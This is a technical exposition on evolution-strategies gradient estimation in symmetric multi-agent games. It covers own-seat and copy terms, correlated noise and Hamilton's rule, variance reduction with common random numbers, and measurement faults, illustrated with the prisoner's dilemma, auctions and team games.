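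The convergence proof that Bichler and colleagues give for the shared-network variant does not account for this difference. It treats a bidder's payoff when everyone uses the same policy as a *potential*, a function that changes by the same amount as a bidder's payoff whenever that bidder alone changes its policy. In the example this function is $(1-x)/3$, which is highest when everybody bids zero. But the algorithm does not climb that function, because it perturbs one seat at a time. The experimental results are consistent with the algorithm but not with the proof. With two bidders and evenly distributed valuations, the learned policy's average payoff against an equilibrium bidder was within about 0.01% of the equilibrium payoff, whereas a bidder at zero would have earned nothing.

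The choice of score matters as well as the choice of seats. *Evolution Strategies for Approximate Solution of Bayesian Games* (Li and Wellman, 2021) uses ES at two levels. The inner search optimises one seat's reply to a given strategy, and the outer search minimises a strategy's *regret*, the most that a player could gain by deviating from it alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both seats cooperate with probability $x$, a seat that switches alone to defection gains $x + x^2$. A search that minimises regret would still end in mutual defection, even if it perturbed both seats together.

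When each of $n$ players has its own weights, the one-seat design needs $n$ evaluations for each draw of noise. An *evaluation* here is one game, or one batch of games, played with a given assignment of weights to seats. Heidekrüger and colleagues estimate that a training step takes on the order of $nPK$ auctions, where $P$ is the number of perturbations and $K$ the batch size. With ten bidders, 64 perturbations and their batches of 262,144, that is about 168 million auctions, which took a single graphics processor 0.73 seconds in their simplest setting. If a symmetric game has one shared network, perturbing one seat is enough, and the factor $n$ disappears.

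### Independent noise in every seat

The factor $n$ also disappears if all players receive noise at the same time. In the method of Martin and Sandholm (2024), in *Joint-perturbation simultaneous pseudo-gradient*, every player has its own weights and its own independent noise $z_i$. One evaluation returns the payoffs $u_1, \ldots, u_n$ of all players, and the estimate for player $i$ is

$$g_i = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,u_i(\theta_1 + \sigma z_1, \ldots, \theta_n + \sigma z_n)\,z_i.$$

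The other players' noise affects $u_i$, but it is unrelated to $z_i$, so on average it contributes nothing to the product. The opponents play slightly altered policies, so the estimate is the own-seat term averaged over those policies.

Martin and Sandholm compared this joint method with the one-seat method in auctions of 10 and 20 bidders. In one of them, every evaluation required solving an optimisation problem to assign items to bidders. After the same number of steps, both methods had reached a similar *exploitability*, the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. The joint method took much less time because it solved one such problem per step, while the one-seat method solved 10 or 20. This speedup requires a simulator that returns every player's payoff from a single run, as most simulators do.

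When the seats share parameters, each seat can play with its own perturbed version of the shared weights. One evaluation then gives $n$ estimates of the own-seat term, one per seat, and averaging them gives the direction for the shared weights. Martin and Sandholm derive their formula from the full table of products of each player's payoff with each player's noise. They keep only the entries where both belong to the same player, which makes sense for finding an equilibrium. The discarded entries are useful for measuring how a policy affects itself through its copies, because for each seat they add up to an estimate of the copy term. Keeping them requires no additional games.

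### Differentiating one copy of the weights

If a program can differentiate the payoff directly, it needs no noise. The shared-parameter simultaneous gradient, which Martin and Sandholm introduced in *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks*, separates the two terms by giving the same numbers two names. Each step works as follows:

1. Make a copy $r$ of the current weights $s$.
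2. Pick a player at random.
3. Let this player act on $r$ and everyone else on $s$.
4. Compute the chosen player's payoff.
5. Differentiate the payoff with respect to $r$ only.

The paper illustrates the last step with the function $xy^2$ at $x = y = 1$. Its slope is 1 in $x$ and 2 in $y$, although both variables have the same value. If they were a single variable, the function would be $x^3$, with a slope of 3. If the function is a payoff, its own-seat term is 1, its copy term is 2 and its full derivative is 3. Differentiating with respect to $s$ would give the copy term without any change to the first four steps.

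One of the paper's test games is a market in which infinitely many firms each choose how much to produce. The price is $2 - 1.8Q$, where $Q$ is total output, and costs vary from firm to firm around an average of 0.5 per unit. If every firm had the average cost, each firm's own-seat term would be the price minus 0.5, because a single firm is too small to move the price. This term would reach zero at a total output of 0.83, where no firm makes a profit. The copy term is $-1.8Q$, the loss to a firm when all the others expand. Following both terms would halve output to 0.42 and raise the price from 0.50 to 1.25, as a cartel would.

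The next table compares the designs for a symmetric game with $n$ seats and shared parameters.

| Design | What multiplies seat 1's payoff | Estimate | Evaluations per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same noise in all seats | the common noise | own-seat + copy term | 1 |
| Noise in seat 1 only | seat 1's noise | own-seat term | 1 ($n$ if each player has its own weights) |
| Same noise in all other seats | the others' noise | copy term | 1 |
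| Independent noise in each seat | seat 1's noise | own-seat term | 1 for all $n$ seats |
| Independent noise in each seat | sum of the others' noise | copy term | none beyond those in the row above |
| Differentiating one copy | no noise | own-seat term | 1, plus the differentiation |

Antithetic pairs double the counts in the rows with noise. Independent noise requires keeping $n$ versions of the network in memory at once, while noise in all seats requires only one.

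### Noise with a chosen correlation

Shared noise and independent noise are the two ends of a range. Suppose that, for each weight, the noise in seat 1 has correlation $\rho$ with the noise for the same weight in every other seat, and is unrelated to the noise for all other weights. Multiply seat 1's payoff by its own noise, as in ordinary ES. The average of $\epsilon_1(A\cdot\epsilon_1)$ is $A$, because each entry of $\epsilon_1$ has variance 1 and is unrelated to the rest. The average of $\epsilon_1(B\cdot\epsilon_2)$ is $\rho B$ by the same reasoning. So

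$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}[F_1\,\epsilon_1] \approx A + \rho B.$$

With $\rho = 1$ this is the full derivative, and with $\rho = 0$ it is the own-seat term. If every combination of noise values is as likely as the same combination with all signs reversed, the approximation is exact when $J$ is quadratic, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and otherwise its error shrinks like $\sigma^2$. The next-largest terms in the payoff are quadratic in the noise, so after the multiplication they contain products of three noise values, which average to zero under this symmetry.

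To produce such noise, draw one common list $z_0$ and a separate list $z_i$ for each seat, all from the standard normal distribution, and set

$$\epsilon_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,z_i.$$

Each $\epsilon_i$ has variance $\rho + (1-\rho) = 1$, and any two share only the common part, so their correlation is $\rho$.

The correlation can also be negative. With two seats, giving seat 2 the exact opposite of seat 1's noise makes $\rho = -1$. In the grid, the corners 2.76 and 1.76 then give a slope of −5, or −1.5 − 3.5. If every pair of $n$ seats has the same correlation, that correlation can't go below $-1/(n-1)$, because three or more seats can't all move opposite to one another.

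Mixing two simpler designs gives the same result. With probability $q$, every seat gets the same noise, so seat 1 plays against its clones. Otherwise, each seat gets independent noise. The product of two seats' noise then averages $q \cdot 1 + (1-q)\cdot 0 = q$, so the estimate is $A + qB$. Playing against clones 30% of the time therefore trains the policy in the same direction as noise with $\rho = 0.3$. The mixture and the correlated noise can give different results when perturbations are large and the payoff is strongly curved, because they have the same correlation but not the same distribution.

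In the prisoner's dilemma, with both seats cooperating with probability $p$, the rule gives

$$A + \rho B = -(1+p) + \rho\,(4-p) = (4\rho - 1) - (1+\rho)\,p.$$

This slope falls as $p$ rises, so training has a single resting point. If $\rho$ is below ¼, the slope is negative even at $p = 0$, and cooperation disappears. If $\rho$ is above ⅔, the slope is still positive at $p = 1$, where it equals $3\rho - 2$, and cooperation becomes complete. In between, training settles where the slope is zero:

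$$p = \frac{4\rho - 1}{1 + \rho}.$$

| $\rho$ | Cooperation after training | Payoff per seat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.56 |
| 0.67 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.00 |

The two thresholds come from the payoff table. Next to a defector, a seat loses 1 point by cooperating (0 instead of 1), and a seat that defects gains 4 points if the other seat cooperates (5 instead of 1). The gain outweighs the loss once $4\rho > 1$. Among cooperators, a seat loses 2 points by cooperating and gains 3 from the other's cooperation, so the condition becomes $3\rho > 2$.

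The same calculation applies to the two-bidder auction, where the bids settle at a share $(1-\rho)/(2-\rho)$ of the valuation. This share is ½ for independent noise, ⅓ for $\rho = 0.5$ and zero for shared noise.

### Relatedness in place of correlation

Evolutionary biologists arrived at this sum long before anyone perturbed a neural network. As Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, recounts, W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964 that natural selection favours a cooperative behaviour if

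$$rb > c,$$

where $c$ is the cost in fitness to the individual that performs it, $b$ is the benefit to the recipient and $r$ is the relatedness of the two. An animal that helps a relative may lose offspring of its own, but the relative probably carries the same genes and passes them on.

In 1996 Peter Taylor and Steven Frank gave the rule a form that applies to continuous traits. Let $W(x, y)$ be the fitness of an individual with trait value $x$ whose partners have the average value $y$. Selection increases the trait if

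$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial x} + r\,\frac{\partial W}{\partial y} > 0.$$

This is the $\rho$ rule with $W$ in place of $J$ and $r$ in place of $\rho$. The own-seat term corresponds to $-c$ and the copy term to $b$.

Biologists call this the *direct fitness* approach because it counts how an individual's partners affect that individual. Hamilton's better-known *inclusive fitness* approach counts how an individual affects itself and its partners, weighting the effects on partners by relatedness. According to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, most biologists consider the two equivalent because they predict the same response to selection. In a symmetric game, the equivalence follows from swapping seats, as in the proof about the group's total payoff. The same measurement can therefore be made by perturbing only one seat and scoring it by its own payoff plus $\rho$ times the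 sum of the other seats' payoffs, which gives $A + \rho B$ without correlated noise.

Relatedness in these formulas is a statistic. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, writes it for a trait with linear effects as $\mathrm{Cov}(p,q)/\mathrm{Var}(p)$, where $p$ is an individual's own value and $q$ its partner's. If all seats receive noise of the same size, this ratio is the perturbation correlation. Common ancestry can make partners alike, but *The inclusive fitness controversy* stresses that the general form of Hamilton's rule also covers similarity with other causes. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, set the relatedness of simulated robots by putting clones into groups, which is the recipe with probability $q$. A group of seven clones and one stranger has a relatedness of (7 · 6)/(8 ·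 7) = 0.75, the probability that two members picked at random are clones of each other.

Lehtonen and Otsuka (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective*, start from the fact that, in a very large population where offspring inherit the trait faithfully, selection changes the average trait by the covariance between trait and fitness, divided by mean fitness. If fitness is linear in an individual's own trait and its partners' traits, this covariance is exactly $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ times the Taylor–Frank sum, however much individuals vary. If fitness is curved, they need *weak selection*, which here means that the trait varies little enough at any one time for a straight line to describe fitness well. In ES the variance of the trait is $\sigma^2$, so weak selection corresponds to small noise.

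Large mutations show what can go wrong. Take a population of defectors and introduce a rare mutant that cooperates with probability $\delta$ and meets its own clone with probability $q$. Its payoff is

$$1 + (4q-1)\,\delta - q\,\delta^2,$$

while the defectors get 1. For small $\delta$ the mutant spreads if $q$ exceeds ¼, as the $\rho$ rule predicts. A mutant that always cooperates has $\delta = 1$ and needs $q$ above ⅓. At the other end, a rare mutant that always defects can spread among full cooperators only if $q$ is below ½, not ⅔. ES with noise of any size in the same game has no such error, because the $\delta^2$ term is the same for positive and negative noise and cancels. Rare mutants that all deviate in the same direction have nothing to cancel it.

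Hamilton's rule with a fixed $b$ and $c$ also requires costs and benefits to be additive. They are not additive in the prisoner's dilemma, where $c = 1 + p$ and $b = 4 - p$ both depend on how common cooperation already is, so the game has two thresholds with a mixed region between them. In a game where helping always costs $c$ and always gives $b$, there is one threshold, $\rho = c/b$, with complete cooperation above it and none below. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* describes how biologists can keep the rule for non-additive cases by using regression to define $b$ and $c$. They regress fitness on an individual's own level of cooperation and its partners', and take cost and benefit from the coefficients. But the resulting values describe the current population and change as it evolves.

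### Tournaments between perturbed policies

Many evolutionary methods let the members of a population play each other. Suppose $N$ members start from the same weights $\theta$, each with its own independent noise $\epsilon_m$, and each plays one game against every other member. Member $m$'s average payoff is, to first order,

$$F_m \approx J(\theta,\theta) + \sigma\,\big(A\cdot\epsilon_m + B\cdot\bar\epsilon_{-m}\big),$$

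where $\bar\epsilon_{-m}$ is the average noise of its opponents. This is independent of $\epsilon_m$, so multiplying by $\epsilon_m$ and averaging leaves only $A$. Such a tournament omits the copy term even though every opponent is a near-copy of the member it plays. What matters for the copy term is whether the opponents share the member's *perturbation*, and sharing its unperturbed weights doesn't help.

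ES programs usually subtract the population's mean fitness from each score, and selection in a population of fixed size does so implicitly, because a member can only increase its share at the expense of others. In a tournament this step changes the answer. The mean fitness is $J(\theta,\theta) + \sigma(A+B)\cdot\bar\epsilon$, with $\bar\epsilon$ the average noise of all $N$ members. Since $\bar\epsilon_{-m} = (N\bar\epsilon - \epsilon_m)/(N-1)$, the difference comes to

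$$F_m - \bar F \approx \sigma\Big(A - \frac{1}{N-1}\,B\Big)\cdot(\epsilon_m - \bar\epsilon).$$

Relative fitness therefore follows the $\rho$ rule with $\rho = -1/(N-1)$. Van Veelen's ratio gives the same number. A member with above-average noise faces opponents whose average noise is slightly below the population's, because their average excludes that member. Gao and colleagues found the same coefficient for GRPO, where the group's average reward takes the place of the mean fitness.

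With two members the effect is large, because hurting the only rival is as good as helping oneself. In the prisoner's dilemma at 0.5, the slope becomes −5 instead of −1.5, and in the two-bidder auction, bids settle at ⅔ of the valuation instead of ½. With ten members, the slope is about −1.9 and bids settle at about 0.53 of the valuation. With thirty, the dilemma's slope is −1.6, close to the own-seat term.

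Combining the two steps causes the problem. If each member plays against unperturbed policies, or against its own clones, subtracting the mean just multiplies the estimate by $(N-1)/N$, without changing its direction. Bichler and colleagues avoid even this scaling, because they subtract the payoff of the unperturbed policy, which doesn't depend on the noise.

In a tournament the remedy is to let members meet themselves. If a member plays its own clone in a fraction $s$ of its games and the other members equally often in the rest, the effective correlation after subtracting the mean is

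$$\rho = s - \frac{1-s}{N-1} = \frac{sN-1}{N-1}.$$

It is zero when $s = 1/N$, which is the case when opponents are drawn at random from the whole population, including the member itself. With ten members, each would have to play its own clone in 32.5% of its games for it to reach the prisoner's dilemma's threshold of ¼.

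## Running the measurement and estimating its error

An experimenter can measure the own-seat term, the copy term and the full derivative of a trained policy by changing its weights slightly and playing games with the result. Training needs a slope for every weight, but a measurement can make do with a single direction in weight space:

1. Fix a checkpoint, which is a saved copy $\theta$ of the weights, and load it into every seat.
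2. Choose a direction $v$ (one number per weight, scaled to a total length of 1) and a step $h$.
3. Play games with $\theta + hv$ in all seats and games with $\theta - hv$ in all seats. Subtract seat 1's average payoff in the second set from its average in the first, and divide by $2h$. The result is the full derivative along $v$.
4. Repeat step 3 with only seat 1 changed. This gives the own-seat term.
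5. Repeat it with only the other seats changed. This gives the copy term.
6. Check that the own-seat term and the copy term add up to the full derivative.

The slopes are easiest to interpret if the direction has a known meaning. It could lead from the checkpoint to a later one, or to a version of the policy fine-tuned to cooperate more. In the second case, a negative own-seat slope and a positive full slope mean that a seat loses by cooperating more on its own but gains if its copies do the same. A random direction is a poor choice for a large network because it is almost perpendicular to the gradient. With $d$ weights, the slope along it is typically $\sqrt{d}$ times smaller than the slope along the gradient, or about 84,000 times smaller for a model with seven billion weights.

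In the prisoner's dilemma, at a cooperation probability of 0.5 and with a step of 0.1, the procedure gives:

| Seats changed | Payoff at +0.1 | Payoff at −0.1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.44 | 2.04 | +2 |
| Seat 1 only | 2.10 | 2.40 | −1.5 |
| Seat 2 only | 2.60 | 1.90 | +3.5 |

The last two slopes add up to the first, as they should.

Steps 3 to 5 evaluate each change in both directions, as an antithetic pair. Martin and Sandholm list two alternatives. The first compares the changed policy with the unchanged one, which takes fewer evaluations because every comparison can reuse the unchanged policy's score. But along a single direction it gives (2.44 − 2.25)/0.1 = 1.9 when both seats change, so the check fails by 0.1. The squared terms that cause this error cancel in an antithetic pair. The second alternative is the basic ES formula, which subtracts nothing and therefore has a large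 variance. In this example, the constant payoff of 2.25 alone would contribute a variance of $(2.25/0.1)^2$, or about 506, per evaluation.

### Noise from single games

The payoffs in the table are exact averages, but a single game returns 0, 1, 3 or 5. Seat 1's payoff has a variance of 3.45 when both seats cooperate with probability 0.6, and 3.64 when they cooperate with probability 0.4. The difference between the payoffs from one game at each setting therefore has a variance of 7.08. Dividing the difference by 0.2 to get a slope divides the variance by 0.04, which makes it about 177.

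Averaging over $N$ pairs gives a standard error of $\sqrt{177/N}$, so reaching 0.5 takes about 700 pairs, or 1,400 games. The one-seat runs need about the same number, since their variances are 183 and 178. With 700 pairs in each run, the slope closest to zero, −1.5, is about 2.9 standard errors from zero.

The check in step 6 is less precise because it combines the errors of all three runs. Its variance is 177 + 183 + 178, or about 539, which gives a standard error of 0.88 after 700 pairs, so a mismatch of 1.5 could easily be due to chance.

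When both seats change together, their payoffs have the same slope, so an experimenter can remove some of this noise by averaging them. In the prisoner's dilemma, one seat gets 5 exactly when the other gets 0, so averaging cuts the variance from 177 to 27. About 110 pairs are then enough.

### Reusing the random numbers

A bigger saving comes from playing both halves of a pair with the same stream of random numbers, a technique called *common random numbers*. *Convergence Rates of Finite Difference Stochastic Approximation Algorithms* (2015) recommends it for estimating slopes from computer simulations. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program can draw a number between 0 and 1 for each seat and let the seat cooperate if the number is below its cooperation probability. With the same draws in both halves, a seat makes the same move at 0.4 and at 0.6 unless its draw falls between them. In 64% of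 pairs neither seat's move changes, so the difference is exactly zero. The variance of the slope falls from 177 to 60.

The next table gives the number of pairs needed for a standard error of 0.5 in the full derivative, using seat 1's payoff only.

| Step | Independent games | Common random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 155 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 710 | 240 |
| 0.05 | 2,920 | 540 |
| 0.01 | 73,700 | 2,940 |

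With independent games, halving the step roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed, because the payoff difference shrinks but the noise does not. With common random numbers, the noise shrinks too, so the number of pairs needed only about doubles. *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* (2025) gives the same rule for simulations in general, with variance proportional to $1/(Nh)$.

Common random numbers also make the check in step 6 much more precise. If all six evaluations use the same draws, the three slopes can disagree only in games where both seats' draws fall between 0.4 and 0.6. The variance of the mismatch is then 0.5 instead of 539. After 240 sets of games, its standard error is about 0.05, so the check can detect even a small fault.

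Language models lose much of this benefit. A small change in the weights can alter an early word of an answer, and the rest of the answer then changes too. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a model with 1.5 billion weights that answered school mathematics problems. With common random numbers, the scores of the two halves of a pair correlated at 0.55 when $\sigma = 0.0001$, but only at 0.13 when $\sigma = 0.001$. On a task where the model processed a fixed set of texts without writing anything, the correlation at the larger $\sigma$ was 0.92.

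Ba and colleagues conclude that subtracting one score from the other reduces variance only if their covariance exceeds half the variance of one of them, and they found no advantage from antithetic pairs in training. But this condition compares the variance of a difference with that of a single score. Measuring a slope along one direction always requires a difference, so any positive correlation between the scores helps. If the two scores have equal variances, a correlation of 0.55 removes 55% of the variance that the difference would have with uncorrelated scores, and a correlation of 0.13 removes 13%.

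Another option is to make the model's answers deterministic. Qiu and colleagues did this with *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks its most likely next word. Some irregularity remains even then. When Dailey and colleagues moved a model's weights along a straight line, its accuracy on Sudoku puzzles jumped up and down over distances far smaller than a normal perturbation. They treat these jumps as noise. Repeating a deterministic evaluation doesn't reduce them, but testing on more puzzles does.

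### The cost of a whole gradient

Estimating the slope for every weight takes far more computation than estimating one slope, even if the games have no noise. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fitness, and suppose the fitness is nearly linear over the range of the perturbation. An antithetic pair then measures the slope $g\cdot\epsilon$ exactly, and ES returns $(g\cdot\epsilon)\,\epsilon$ as its estimate of $g$.

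We can split the noise, as Dailey and colleagues do, into a part $u$ along the gradient and $d-1$ parts perpendicular to it. Along the gradient the estimate is $|g|u^2$, which has the correct mean $|g|$ and a variance of $2|g|^2$. In each perpendicular direction the estimate should be zero, but it is $|g|u$ times an unrelated random number, with a variance of $|g|^2$. The total variance is

$$2|g|^2 + (d-1)|g|^2 = (d+1)\,|g|^2.$$

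Averaging over $N$ pairs divides the expected squared error by $N$, so it takes about $d$ pairs for the error to shrink to the size of the gradient. Without noise in the games, changing the weights one at a time would give the exact gradient with the same number of pairs.

Noise in the games adds roughly $d$ times as much variance to an estimate of the whole gradient as to an estimate of a single slope. *Generalizing Gaussian Smoothing for Random Search* (2022) gives the antithetic estimate for $L$ directions, with several random draws of the simulation for each. If the total number of draws is fixed, the variance of the whole gradient estimate is lowest when every draw uses a new direction. To estimate a single slope, however, all the games should use the same direction.

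With seven billion weights and 30 noiseless pairs, an ES estimate has a cosine of only about 0.00007 with the gradient it estimates. A cosine near zero between an ES update and a policy gradient is therefore not evidence that the two methods follow different slopes. It is better to compare their slopes along a few chosen directions.

Policy gradients don't have this problem with dimension, because ordinary differentiation gives an estimate for every weight from one game. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, they also need fewer games to estimate a single slope. The joint likelihood-ratio estimator has a variance of 36 per game, or 4.5 after subtracting a constant baseline of 2.25 from the payoff. With the baseline, it reaches a standard error of 0.5 in 18 games, while ES with common random numbers needs 240 pairs, or 480 games.

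The policy gradient's advantage over ES shrinks as games get longer. A policy gradient multiplies the payoff by a sum with one term for each move. Salimans and colleagues argue that these terms are nearly uncorrelated, so the variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of moves. The joint estimator's sum is even longer because it includes every seat's moves. ES draws its noise once per game, so its variance doesn't depend on the number of moves unless the payoff itself becomes more variable. *Efficient Sample Reuse in Policy Gradients with Parameter-based Exploration* (2013) describes this advantage of ES for a closely related method. According to *Trajectory-wise Control Variates for Variance Reduction in Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), the variance of policy gradients can in the worst case grow exponentially with the length of the task.

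In practice, policy gradients can still outperform evolution strategies (ES) on long tasks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Martínez and colleagues found that ES took about 20 times as long to converge as the policy-gradient method PPO, although ES gave more consistent results across runs.

### Why small populations can train large models

The variance of $(d+1)|g|^2$ seems to rule out training a large language model with 30 perturbations, yet Qiu and colleagues did it. Dailey and colleagues explain this by asking how much harm the error does. In their model of an update with step size $\alpha$, the expected improvement is a gain from the part along the gradient minus a penalty of

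$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\,\mathrm{tr}\,Q,$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\,Q$ adds up how sharply the score curves downwards in every direction. The gain along the gradient does not depend on the population size $N$. A larger population only reduces the penalty, and once the penalty is small, more perturbations bring little.

For a model with seven billion weights and a population of 30, the random part of an update is calculated to be about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. The model improves anyway because changing the weights in most directions hardly affects its score. In measurements on Sudoku, the improvement from a single update rose with the population size and levelled off at about 30.

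Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, similarly suggest that a small set of strongly curved directions accounts for most of the improvement. *Neural Thickets* (2026) connects this explanation with earlier findings that fine-tuning often succeeds within a small random subset of directions. It would also explain why larger models don't need larger populations. Ba and colleagues compared populations of 16 and 64 on school mathematics. After 300 updates, the larger population's average reward was higher by 0.035 for a model with half a billion weights, by 0.005 for one with 1.5 billion and by 0.003 for one with three billion.

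Some small populations fail for a simpler reason, which is how their scores are normalised. Many ES programs convert scores to *z-scores* by subtracting the population's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. With two members, the z-scores are always +1 and −1 if the scores differ at all, so an accidental difference counts as much as a real one. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) reports that training with two perturbations and right-or-wrong rewards improved models of up to seven billion weights without this normalisation. With it, performance got worse or collapsed.

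A small population is enough to train a policy but not to measure its copy term for each weight. Errors along flat directions don't hurt the model's score, but they remain in the gradient estimate, and a single update with 30 perturbations gives very little information about the slope for any particular weight.

### Error from large steps

A large step reduces noise, but it may no longer measure the slope at the checkpoint. With the same noise in every seat, ES follows the slope of

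$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta + \sigma\epsilon,\; \theta + \sigma\epsilon)\big],$$

the average payoff of a perturbed policy against equally perturbed copies. Shared noise makes the seats vary together, so this average includes the benefits and losses of coordinated changes. In the prisoner's dilemma the extra term is the constant $-\sigma^2$, which leaves the slope unchanged. In other games the extra term depends on the weights, and it can then reverse the sign.

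Take a game in which three players each choose whether to join a hunt. A player who stays home gets 1. A player who joins gets 7 if all three join and nothing otherwise. If a seat joins with probability $x$ and the other two each join with probability $y$, its expected payoff is

$$J(x,y) = 7xy^2 + 1 - x.$$

At $x = y = 0.2$ the own-seat term is −0.72 and the copy term is +0.56, so the full derivative is −0.16. A step of 0.2 in all seats instead gives a slope of +0.12, since the payoff is 1.048 when everyone joins with probability 0.4 and 1 when nobody joins. The large step overstates the reward for hunting together because it makes all three players more likely to join at the same time.

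The check in step 6 shows the problem. At this step, the runs that change seat 1 alone and the other seats alone still give −0.72 and +0.56. Their sum is −0.16, which differs from the full slope of +0.12 by 0.28. At a step of 0.1, the full slope is −0.09 and the mismatch is 0.07. For small steps, this kind of error is proportional to $h^2$, so halving the step divides it by four. A mismatch that stays the same when the step shrinks suggests a fault in the set-up.

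With two step sizes, the $h^2$ error can also be removed by multiplying the slope at the smaller step by four, subtracting the slope at the larger step, and dividing by three. Here that gives (4 · (−0.09) − 0.12)/3 = −0.16, the correct value. The correction amplifies sampling noise, so the slope at the smaller step has to be precise.

Normally distributed noise makes the error three times as large as a fixed step of the same typical size would, because ES gives more weight to large draws. The perturbation also moves all $d$ weights at once, over a total distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the theorem of Sarkar and colleagues requires $\sigma$ to shrink as the network grows.

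Dailey and colleagues looked for the best compromise. In their model, the best noise size is

$$\sigma_* = \left(\frac{2\,\sigma_\xi^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,Q^2}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $\sigma_\xi$ is the standard deviation of the evaluation noise. Noisier scores call for larger perturbations and stronger curvature for smaller ones. They also tested 300 random directions at several step sizes. Directions that scored relatively well at small steps usually did so at large steps too, although the correlation weakened as the step sizes moved further apart. This suggests that fairly large steps can still rank directions in a language model. But the tests used single-player puzzles, where the joint effects that reversed the sign in the hunting game cannot occur.

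### Faults and the errors they cause

Most faults in the set-up shift the result in a predictable direction. The table shows their effect in the prisoner's dilemma at 0.5 with a step of 0.1.

| Fault | Result | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Other seats keep the unchanged weights in the all-seats run | −1.5 | +2 |
| Each seat draws its own noise in the all-seats run | −1.5 | +2 |
| The other seat cooperates 0.02 more in the plus half of a one-seat run | −1.16 | −1.5 |
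| Greedy decoding replaces random moves in the all-seats run | +10 | +2 |
| Ranks replace payoffs in each of the three runs | +5, −5, +5 | +2, −1.5, +3.5 |

The first fault can happen when a training system keeps an older checkpoint as the opponent, a common arrangement in self-play. The second happens when each seat runs in a separate process and generates noise from its own random seed. Both faults remove the copy term from the result, so the estimate is too low in games where the copies' change helps a seat and too high where it hurts. In the two-bidder auction at the equilibrium bid, for instance, the result would be 0 instead of −⅓. The check in step 6 then fails by the full size of the copy term. An experimenter can also catch these faults directly by recording a checksum of the weights in every seat.

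If training continues during the measurement, the two halves of a pair may face different opponents. The opponents' improvement then looks like an effect of the change in seat 1. In the table, a drift of 0.02 can hide almost a quarter of the loss from cooperating.

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely move, which changes the policy itself. A policy that cooperates with probability 0.6 will always cooperate, and one at 0.4 will always defect. The payoffs are then 3 and 1, which gives a slope of +10. Greedy decoding is appropriate only if the policy also chooses moves this way in training or use.

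Many ES programs replace payoffs by their ranks, as Salimans and colleagues do, so that a few extreme scores don't dominate an update. *Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement* (2025) notes that ranking before subtraction multiplies the slope by a positive constant that depends on how the scores are distributed. Each of the three runs has its own constant, so their slopes no longer add up. When single games are noisy, ranking can even change a slope's sign. Suppose a policy gives up a guaranteed payoff of 1 for a one-in-ten chance of 20. Its average payoff doubles, but it ranks lower in nine games out of ten. The measurement should therefore use raw payoffs, without ranks or z-scores.

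A last fault arises when an experimenter estimates the copy term by subtracting a per-seat policy gradient from an ES slope. This only works if both methods use the same payoff, but policy gradients often discount later rewards, for example by a factor of 0.99 per time step, while ES normally counts all rewards in full. Suppose a seat loses 1 point now by cooperating and gains 3 points 150 steps later, because the other players respond to its move. The own-seat slope is +2 without discounting, but with discounting the 3 points count as only 0.66 and the policy gradient gives −0.34. Subtracting this from the ES slope would add 2.34 to the copy term, even though that amount comes entirely from the seat's own moves. If the gains came first and the losses later, the error would have the opposite sign.

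Extra reward terms cause the same problem. In the mathematics runs of Ba and colleagues, a wrong answer in the required format still earned 0.1. A bonus like this has to be in both scores or neither. The check in step 6 can't detect such a mismatch, because all three ES runs use the same payoff and so their results agree. Measuring the own-seat term with ES as well, by changing seat 1 alone, avoids the comparison.

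## What the measurement shows in different kinds of game

The signs and relative sizes of the own-seat and copy terms depend mainly on how the seats' payoffs are related. If all seats share one payoff, the two terms have the same sign. In a social dilemma they have opposite signs, and in a symmetric zero-sum game they cancel exactly.

### Games with a common payoff

In a *common-payoff game*, every seat receives the same payoff, so anything seat 2 does changes seat 1's payoff as much as seat 2's. If the game is also symmetric and has $n$ seats, each of the other $n-1$ seats adds an amount equal to the own-seat term, and together these amounts make up the copy term. The full derivative is then $n$ times the own-seat term, so a per-seat policy gradient and ES with shared noise point in the same direction and differ only in scale.

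Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, give an example with two self-driving taxis. One group of passengers wants to go home and another wants to go to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. If the taxis drive to work with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected payoff is

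$$U(p,q) = 1 + p + q - 2pq.$$

With one shared policy, $q = p$, so the own-seat term and the copy term are both $1 - 2p$, and the full derivative is $2 - 4p$. At $p = 0.3$ they are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. All three reach zero at $p = 0.5$, where each taxi chooses either option with probability 0.5 and the average payoff is 1.5.

The fixed ratio between the terms is also a check on the experiment. If the copy term in a two-seat team game differs clearly from the own-seat term, either the set-up has a fault or the payoffs are not really common, perhaps because each seat also gets an individual bonus. An estimator that subtracts the seats' average payoff from each seat's payoff fails completely in team games, because the payoffs are all equal and every difference is zero.

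Emmons and colleagues prove that in a common-payoff game, any locally optimal shared policy is also a Nash equilibrium. That is, if no small change made by all seats together would raise the payoff, then no change by a single seat would raise it either, however large.

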